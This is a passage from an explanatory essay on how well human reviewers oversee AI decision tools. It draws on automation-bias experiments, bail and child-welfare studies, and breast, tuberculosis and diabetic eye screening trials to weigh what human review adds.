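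Suppose she has one override left and two days to use it, and there is a 50% chance that tomorrow will bring a case in which an override would help. If an override gains 10 points in every such case, saving it for tomorrow is worth 5 points on average, so she should use it on a 10-point case today. Now suppose that an override gains only 1 point in nine out of ten such cases and 91 points in the tenth. The average gain is still 10 points, and saving the override is still worth 5, but if today's case is worth only 1 point, she should wait.

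The central theorem is that a reviewer's decisions about when to override the AI should depend on how the gains from overriding are distributed across cases, not on their overall size. If every gain were a hundred times larger, waiting would also be worth a hundred times more, so she would make the same choices. She should save her overrides if a few cases offer far larger gains than the rest, and use them early and routinely if the gains are all similar.

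Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The caseworkers had no formula to override then, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice with a small decision tree and counted departures from it. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would move someone down to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of a departure in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

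The Monday pattern fits a caseworker who uses overrides early, but Pokharel and colleagues say that weekend staffing could also explain it, since households that waited until Monday might be worse off. They treat the link with free places as a consistency check, because caseworkers could respond to scarcity without rationing their discretion as the model describes. They expect people to hold back more overrides where a rare one can prevent a disaster, as in intensive care, but haven't tested this. Security screening seems to be another such setting.

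Someone who thinks each person is owed a judgment will find this model hard to accept. The man flying to his father's funeral could miss his plane because the officer was saving her time for a more important case. But if she has 200 flags to check before lunch, she is already rationing her attention, probably without a plan. The model at least shows the shortage to the people who set the budget and could hire a second officer.

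### Where the costs come from

All of these calculations require a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, and no dataset contains one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning* introduces the subject by saying that missing a cancer is much more serious than a false positive, and that missing a terrorist with a bomb is much more harmful than searching an innocent passenger. Almost everyone would agree, but in the example above, 50 times and 500 times are both "much more", and they lead to opposite conclusions about where to put the human.

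Elkan notes that costs needn't be in money and can include wasted time or the severity of an illness. But they must all be measured on one scale, and some people deny that this is possible. They might say that no number of missed flights is as bad as a death. Taken literally, this makes C_miss infinite and the threshold zero, so the agency would have to stop everyone, which no airport does. Any agency that clears some people accepts some risk of a miss. One that deliberately sets its threshold at 1% is acting as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so it may as well state that figure and defend it.

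That reply shows that agencies can't avoid making the trade, but it doesn't show that adding up harms is always fair. A woman can weigh a missed cancer against a needless biopsy for herself, since she faces both risks, but the man at the airport is searched for other people's safety. The formula also counts 72 false alarms the same way whether they fall on 72 people or on one man who shares a suspect's name and gets stopped every month. An agency could count a repeated stop as more harmful than a first one, or require a human decision before imposing some burdens, whatever the ratio, but either is a moral choice that somebody has to make before applying the formula.

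One-directional authority, in which the machine can make only favourable decisions, seems to avoid some of these problems only if waiting doesn't count as a burden. In Canada the machine can't refuse a visa, but it helps decide which applications get a quick approval and which wait for an officer. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the government's impact assessment of the visa system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The applicants described waiting as a serious harm in itself, which the assessment doesn't adequately capture. New Canadian Media reports that delays disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, while the department rated such effects as moderate and reversible at most.

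People whose applications went smoothly have less reason to post on Reddit, and the posts can't show that the sorting caused any particular delay. An applicant might have waited just as long if officers had read every file in order. But a missed wedding can't be undone, and a delay is easy to leave out of C_false because there is no decision the applicant can point to. One of the lawyers, Yameena Ansari, says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them, and that the records they can see don't show whether the system played any part.

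A system that can only approve people can still treat them unequally if it approves some groups more readily and leaves others in the queue. According to New Canadian Media, no independent review has examined whether Canada's visa sorting does this.

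## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

Psychologists have tried since the 1990s to measure how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce, first with pilots and later with radiologists, judges and civil servants.

A model can mislead a reviewer in two ways. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong output even though other evidence contradicts it, for example by recalling a healthy woman because the model marked a harmless spot. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something, such as a tumour, because the model didn't mark it.

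### Eighty students in a flight simulator

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared 80 students using a simple flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half without. All of them had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on the map. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told the students who had the aid that the gauges and map were always right but the aid sometimes wasn't.

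The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, gave no warning of six, and recommended the wrong response to another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it gave no warning of, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations 65% of the time, although the gauges or map in front of them showed that the recommendations were wrong.

According to the paper's abstract, people without the aid did better. That is true of the events where the aid failed, but Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same research, also gives overall scores, and on those the students with the aid did better:

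| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students got about 11 responses right that they would otherwise have got wrong, and about six wrong that they would otherwise have got right. But someone deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs to compare the aided students with the computer alone. If the computer had acted on its own recommendations, it would have been right on 88 of 100 events. The students caught between five and six of its 12 errors but got about five of its correct announcements wrong, so adding a human improved the score by less than one event in 100.

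These were students doing an unfamiliar task on 1990s software, but professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. They had five other indicators to check, and said afterwards that the warning alone wouldn't justify a shutdown. In another experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots often "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. So an agency can't learn whether its reviewers check the evidence just by asking them.

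### How a reviewer comes to follow a wrong output

When a program marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, a radiologist may look less carefully at the rest of the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, that tested this with eye-tracking cameras. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial program. When the program missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they had read the same cases without it. They also looked at slightly fewer places per second (0.44 compared with 0.47). This drop was small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so the readers may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them.

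A program's output can affect how a reviewer interprets what she sees. People tend to start from the first figure they receive and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, point out that many public agencies show officials the system's assessment first and then ask them only to confirm or change it, so the officials never have to state a judgment of their own. In Catalonia, officials disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Of the prisoners it rated high-risk, 18% went on to reoffend, a figure the system didn't show the officials. That doesn't prove they should have disagreed more often, since 18% may be well above the average risk.

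Checking a program feels pointless when its errors are rare, as when a radiologist has checked its readings of the last 300 mammograms and found them all correct. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. This is a problem for human oversight, because a more accurate model gives its reviewers less practice at catching mistakes.

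Time pressure makes this worse, because agreeing with the program is faster than disagreeing, which usually requires a closer look and perhaps a written explanation. A reviewer may also expect more blame if she departs from the program. If she and the program both miss a cancer, she can blame the program, but if she dismisses a mark that turns out to be cancer, there is a record that the program flagged it. In the flight simulator, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. But they were asked about this afterwards, so some may have been excusing their mistakes.

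Reviewers can follow a computer's wrong advice even when they don't think it is infallible. The students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, and still followed it when it was wrong.

### Wrong advice about scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine.

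| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of mammograms correctly by themselves, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points rather than 60. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms. A real program that made mistakes that often would probably not stay in use for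 long, and radiologists might be less alert to errors from a program that was nearly always right.

Experience seems to help, though studies disagree about how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they saw the marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to conclude that false marks don't affect experts.

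In the Nottingham study, readers' specificity on healthy women's mammograms that the program had wrongly marked rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers suggest that readers can dismiss false marks, so developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers. Another explanation is that the program made readers more willing to clear women in general. It gave each mark a score out of 100, and in one published example the false marks scored 35 or less. Low scores may have reassured readers, as the absence of marks seems to have done. That would explain both the extra missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. The order of the rounds may also have affected the results, because each reader did the AI round second.

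Wrong advice can also change a doctor's recommendation without changing how she reads the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, gave trainee radiologists wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly under BI-RADS, they still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. The opposite, a wrong category with the right recommendation, happened in only 4.3% of evaluations, so a hospital that checked only the categories would miss most of the harm.

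### Distrust and selective adherence

People can also trust a model too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes discounted its forecasts, even when it did better than the human alternative. A reviewer with this aversion catches some errors but also rejects many correct outputs.

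Experts sometimes hardly respond to a model's score. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of the applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and no rule required them to act on the score. This is good evidence that experts don't always follow a score, but it can't show whether they were right to ignore it, because there is no correct answer to who should be admitted.

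Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and doubting it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this and for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of their performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

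In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and expert predictions. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch scandal over false accusations of welfare fraud, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination.

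In these experiments, people showed automation bias only if they deferred to an algorithm more than they would to a person. Someone who follows bad advice equally from both would show no automation bias by this measure, but would still be a poor safeguard.

Selective adherence can make a fair model unfair. Suppose a system wrongly flags 500 people from each of two groups, and an officer clears 80% of them in one group but only 60% in the other. Her review helps both groups, but it leaves 100 false flags in the first and 200 in the second. According to Lee and colleagues, judges in Kentucky overrode the score-based default in the state's bail reform in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

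### Whether overrides improve on the model

Reviewers who feel free to disagree with a model must also do so in the right cases. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American teenagers' scores in a maths test. Participants could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentile points. One group had to accept the advice unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

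People who could adjust the algorithm's advice were less likely to change it when it was badly wrong than when it was slightly wrong, and when they did correct the worst advice, they tended to make smaller changes. They were also more confident in their predictions than people who had to accept the advice. Their predictions after receiving the advice appeared less accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The finding about which errors people corrected is therefore more important than the paper's broad claim that a human in the loop reduces accuracy.

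The result is less surprising given that the participants saw the same nine facts about each student as the model, such as family background and favourite subject. The largest errors presumably concerned students who did much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and nothing on the screen identified them. Sele and Chugunova say the effect of review probably depends on the reviewer's expertise and access to the evidence.

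The Allegheny County child welfare staff whom Green cites were better at catching the model's errors. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike the students in Switzerland, they had information of their own, since they had taken the calls and could look up the family's records.

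Judges usually have extra information too, but most of them don't seem to use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. Such decisions are hard to assess because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But defendants were assigned to stricter or more lenient judges largely by chance, which let the researchers estimate how similar detained defendants would have behaved.

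"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

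Letting only the best reviewers override the model could work, but an agency would first have to identify them. If 100 equally poor reviewers each made 20 overrides in a year, some would have good records by luck, and the top ten would probably do worse the next year. The agency would also need to know what happened to the people its reviewers cleared and detained.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. It also did worse in decision-making tasks, which would include screening.

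These experiments predate current models. Where newer models have become more accurate than people, the pattern suggests that human review is now more likely to reduce accuracy, but only new experiments could confirm that. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the possibility that reviewers find a generative model's mistakes harder to doubt than errors in a bare score, because the model writes fluently and confidently. The studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

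### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch a model's errors only while she can still do the task herself. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that doctors lose this ability. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres started using AI to point out adenomas, but they still performed some colonoscopies without it.

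Researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, either in the three months before their centres introduced it or in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without AI.

One explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the computer to point things out. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also a surprisingly short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have become less attentive without becoming less able, which would be easier to reverse. The result is still relevant even though the AI in this study is now several years old, because a better program would give doctors even less reason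 to search for themselves.

If the effect is real, it also undermines the tests that agencies use to decide who should have final authority. A hospital might find that its doctors do better than a program and put them in charge of it, but a year later the comparison might no longer hold. The hospital would notice only if it kept testing its doctors without the program.

### Judging first

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's output. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged three fictional criminal cases based on witness statements. The supposed AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. When it was wrong, people who saw its assessment first were less accurate than people who had already given their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people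 predicting defendants' behaviour were most accurate when they made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then gave a final answer.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* shows that wrong advice can still make people less accurate when they judge first. Participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answers. Correct feedback improved their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback reduced it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. These losses are much smaller than the gaps in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

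Having reviewers judge each case before they see the model's prediction is the best supported of these remedies, though most of the evidence comes from short online experiments with members of the public. It also uses up much of the time that the agency bought the model to save, because reviewers have to examine every case properly. The agency could instead do this for a random sample of cases, which would take less time and still show how often the model changed reviewers' minds and whether they were right to change them.

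### Warnings and planted errors

Skitka tested several other remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither kind of error changed significantly when a second person helped to monitor the flight, when the screen displayed the word "Verify" with each instruction, or when the researchers told the students that they must check. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary training, but they missed as many of the events that the aid failed to announce.

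The EU's AI Act will require that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias and that two people verify some biometric matches. In this experiment, awareness reduced one kind of error by about a third, and adding a second person didn't help. But the pairs worked together, while the Act requires separate checks. Two people who can't see each other's answers have less opportunity to leave the work to each other.

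Training can also expose reviewers to planted errors. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience an aid's failures while learning to control a simulated industrial process. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though the training didn't completely eliminate inadequate checking. The study is old and had only 24 participants.

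An agency can also keep planting errors after training. Suppose a program makes one error in every 500 outputs and a reviewer checks 100 outputs a day. She will encounter a real error about once a working week. If the agency plants two more each day, she will encounter about 11 a week, and the agency will know how many of the planted ones she catches, which would give it a direct measure of effective authority.

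Planting errors among a reviewer's cases can measure how often she catches them, but a reliable estimate takes time. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors in two weeks, her true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. The planted cases must also resemble real ones, include wrong clearances as well as wrong flags, and be removed before anyone acts on them.

### Uncertainty, time and blame

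Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammogram study. This might help reviewers decide where to look harder, but the study didn't test it. The students in the flight simulator knew that the aid could be wrong and still followed it, so a general reliability figure is probably not enough. A probability for each case would be more useful, but it can't draw attention to a tumour that the program hasn't marked. It could even do harm if readers stop looking when the score is low.

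More time seems to help, particularly if reviewers spend it on the right cases. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that people who had longer to decide relied less on an AI's initial answer. They recommend giving people more time when the AI is unsure, but that wouldn't help when the AI is confidently wrong. In the Nottingham study, readers spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none, so the cancers the program missed completely were likely to get the least attention. An agency could set a minimum time for unmarked cases, but it can't guarantee that reviewers will use that time to look.

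The evidence is mixed on whether making reviewers accountable encourages them to check. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

There seems to be little direct evidence on protecting reviewers who override a model in good faith. An agency could at least stop making agreement the easier option. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a score but not to follow one. The county could have asked for reasons in a random sample of both kinds of decision, so that staff had to be ready to defend following a score as well as rejecting it.

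## What human review adds in disease screening

Breast screening programmes were checking radiologists' work long before they had AI. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, a practice called double reading. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, the decision whether to recall the woman usually goes to a third radiologist or a meeting. Double reading shows how much a second radiologist adds to the first, which is a useful benchmark for an AI program that might replace the second.

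### The second radiologist

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* draws on 257,671 Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018. The first radiologist's sensitivity was 63.7%, and double reading with arbitration raised it to 73.9%. Specificity was about 98% either way, because arbitration removes many of the false alarms that a second reader adds.

Among 100,000 women of whom 800 have cancer, raising sensitivity by ten percentage points would mean finding about 80 more cancers. A second radiologist would need to do 100,000 extra readings to find them, or roughly 1,200 for each cancer. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) found a median of 25 seconds per reading in Norway, but allowed a minute in their estimates to be safe. At a minute each, the second radiologist would spend about 20 hours reading for each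 extra cancer found. Health services short of radiologists would like to know whether AI could do this work.

### What the Swedish trial tested

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to double reading without AI or to reading with the AI program Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms, and two read the tenth that Transpara scored as riskiest. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers and colleagues excluded 19 women from the analysis.

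| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method isn't much worse than the old one. The researchers set the limit in advance at an interval cancer rate 20% higher than with double reading. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The program passed because the top of that interval was below 1.20.

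But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), an article from the journal that published the trial, describes a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but the researchers presented these counts only as description.

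The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but its benefit to the women is less clear. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Because the women were randomly assigned to two groups of almost equal size, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening round or never. Finding a cancer two years early can save a woman's life, while finding one that would never have harmed her leads to needless treatment. Both count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, finding 338 cancers at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78%. Results from later screening rounds should help clarify the benefit, because if AI mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner, radiologists should find fewer of them next time.

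The trial is good evidence that a screening programme can drop the second radiologist for about nine mammograms in ten if AI sorts the mammograms and assists the first radiologist. It cannot show what would happen with no radiologist, because at least one read every mammogram in both groups. Gommers told ecancer that the study doesn't support replacing professionals with AI. The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists who were moderately to highly experienced.

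### Reading the mammograms a program calls normal

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, gives a better idea of what the remaining human adds. Radiologists used a program called Vara, which tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal, and they read those too. For the most suspicious 1.5%, Vara showed nothing until the radiologist had entered a judgment. If the radiologist called the mammogram unsuspicious, Vara showed an alert marking the suspicious area, which the radiologist had to accept or reject. Having people judge before they see the AI's prediction is the best-supported remedy for automation bias.

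According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. Doctors then recalled 541 of the women and found 204 cancers, which shows what the program added to the radiologists' judgment in these cases. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. It will take years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer, and therefore what the rejections added to the program's predictions.

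The mammograms tagged as normal are more informative. The group with AI had 154,891 of them. Radiologists and their colleagues overruled the tag and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. In the earlier formula for the value of a review, that counts as 20 corrected misses and 1,885 new false alarms. Even without counting the radiologists' time, reading these mammograms was worthwhile only if a missed cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Each reading took 39 seconds on average, so reading all of them once would take almost 1,700 hours. That is about 84 hours for each cancer found, compared with about 20 for the second radiologist in the Danish example.

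The PRAIM researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read. Compared with screening without AI, the programme would have recalled 15% fewer women and found 16.7% more cancers. The actual increase in cancers found, with radiologists reading every mammogram, was 17.6%.

This hypothetical calculation is the closest either study comes to removing the human. It counts only the cancers that radiologists found among the normal-tagged mammograms, so it leaves out any they missed. The tag itself may have made them less alert. Where neither radiologist used the AI software, and so neither saw its tags, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that it had classed as normal, nearly twice the rate in the group with AI. But they recalled a slightly smaller share of those women (1.1% compared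 with 1.2%), which doesn't suggest that radiologists using the AI had stopped looking. With so few cancers, the difference in detection rates may be due to chance.

A more serious weakness in PRAIM's comparison between screening with and without AI is that radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the mammograms it tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts at once. As a result, women who were more likely to have cancer tended to be in the group without AI. The researchers had to replace their original analysis with a method that gives most weight to mammograms about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

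| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The claim that AI finds more cancers without recalling more women depends on the adjustment, which held up in several checks and may well be right. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. At least one author is affiliated with Vara's maker.

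In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI program read every mammogram separately. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the program alone would have led to 98% as many detected cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). "Alone" is slightly misleading, since a meeting of radiologists still decided whether to recall the women the program flagged.

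All this suggests that human reviewers add much more by checking the mammograms a program flags than by checking those it clears. In the MASAI trial, radiologists decided that most of the women with the program's highest score needed no further tests.

### Britain's trial of AI as a second reader

The EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will test more directly whether a program can be the second reader. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The researchers will randomly assign each clinic day to one of three methods:

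- Two experts read each mammogram without AI.
- One expert reads each mammogram, and then a program looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
- A program reads first, and its result determines whether one or two experts read the mammogram. They can see that result, and mammograms with very high scores always go to arbitration.

Each centre will use one program, chosen at random. AI will count as a worthwhile improvement only if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and leads to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000.

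NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced that the first women had received invitations and that recruitment had begun in Cambridge, with other sites to follow. Recruitment should continue until November 2028, and the figures on interval cancers will take longer. The trial is supposed to find out whether the technology lets one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently", but the Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) had already claimed that it does.

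EDITH won't show whether a screening programme needs the first human reader, either. The University of Warwick, which helps run the trial, says an expert will read every image and human arbitration will settle the final decisions. But if one expert and the AI both clear a woman, a second person doesn't have to look at her mammogram.

### Why two judgments can be worth little more than one

Experiments suggest that radiologists often combine AI predictions with their own judgment incorrectly, and so benefit less from AI than they could. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI program's probability estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the program didn't use.

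Having the patient's history made radiologists more accurate, but having the program's estimates did not, on average, even though the program alone was more accurate than most of them. The estimates improved accuracy when the program's confidence was high and reduced it when its confidence was low. Radiologists also took slightly longer when they had the estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's estimate too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

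A made-up example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of a tumour, or odds of 1 to 99. A radiologist notices a shadow that is ten times as common in people with tumours, which raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A program then flags the X-ray, and its flags are also ten times as common in people with tumours. If the program picked up something unrelated to the shadow, the odds rise to 100 to 99, or about 50%. If it reacted to the same shadow, its flag adds almost nothing and the chance is still about 9%. A radiologist who can't tell which happened may order a needless biopsy or dismiss a real warning. This is also why screening programmes want their two human readers to work independently.

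A radiologist can give a program too little weight on average and still follow it in some of the cases where it is wrong. So the finding that these radiologists gave the program too little weight doesn't contradict the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists readily followed made-up ratings. It is also hard to predict which radiologists will do better with AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), a group that included Agarwal, compared 140 radiologists and found that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who benefited.

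Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a human or the program alone, rather than to a human with the program's advice. This doesn't contradict the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared radiologists who had AI with two radiologists who didn't, not with AI alone. Part of the benefit in that trial may also have come from sorting the mammograms. The X-ray experiment had no real patients at stake, but it gives a reason to doubt that adding a human to a good program necessarily improves it.

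### Tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease

Health services already let programs read images without a human in two kinds of screening. In 2021, WHO recommended that programs may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the evidence for it low-certainty. In the studies it considered, the programs had sensitivities of 90% to 92% and specificities of 23% to 66%, compared with 82% to 93% and 14% to 63% for human readers.

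The ranges are wide because the studies covered very different groups of people. Comparing programs and radiologists on the same X-rays is more useful. In 2021, Qin and colleagues did this with X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, and all five programs they tested were more accurate than the Bangladeshi radiologists. At 90% sensitivity, the best program had a specificity of about 74%.

A flag from the screening program would be a poor basis for treating anyone, but it leads to a laboratory test for tuberculosis, usually on a sample of what the person coughs up, so nobody needs to start treatment because of the flag alone. Health officials still choose the score above which the program flags someone, and they have to set it for the local population because the same score can mean different things in different places.

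Diabetic eye screening looks for damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first program it had allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. In a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues at ten primary care sites, the program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The trial compared the program's results with those of a specialist reading centre, so it doesn't show whether local eye doctors would have done better.

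If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a program with those figures would refer about 87 of them, along with about 84 healthy people. It would miss 13, who would normally have another test a year later. Because the disease usually develops slowly, that test may still be in time for many of them. A year's delay can matter more with a fast-growing breast cancer.

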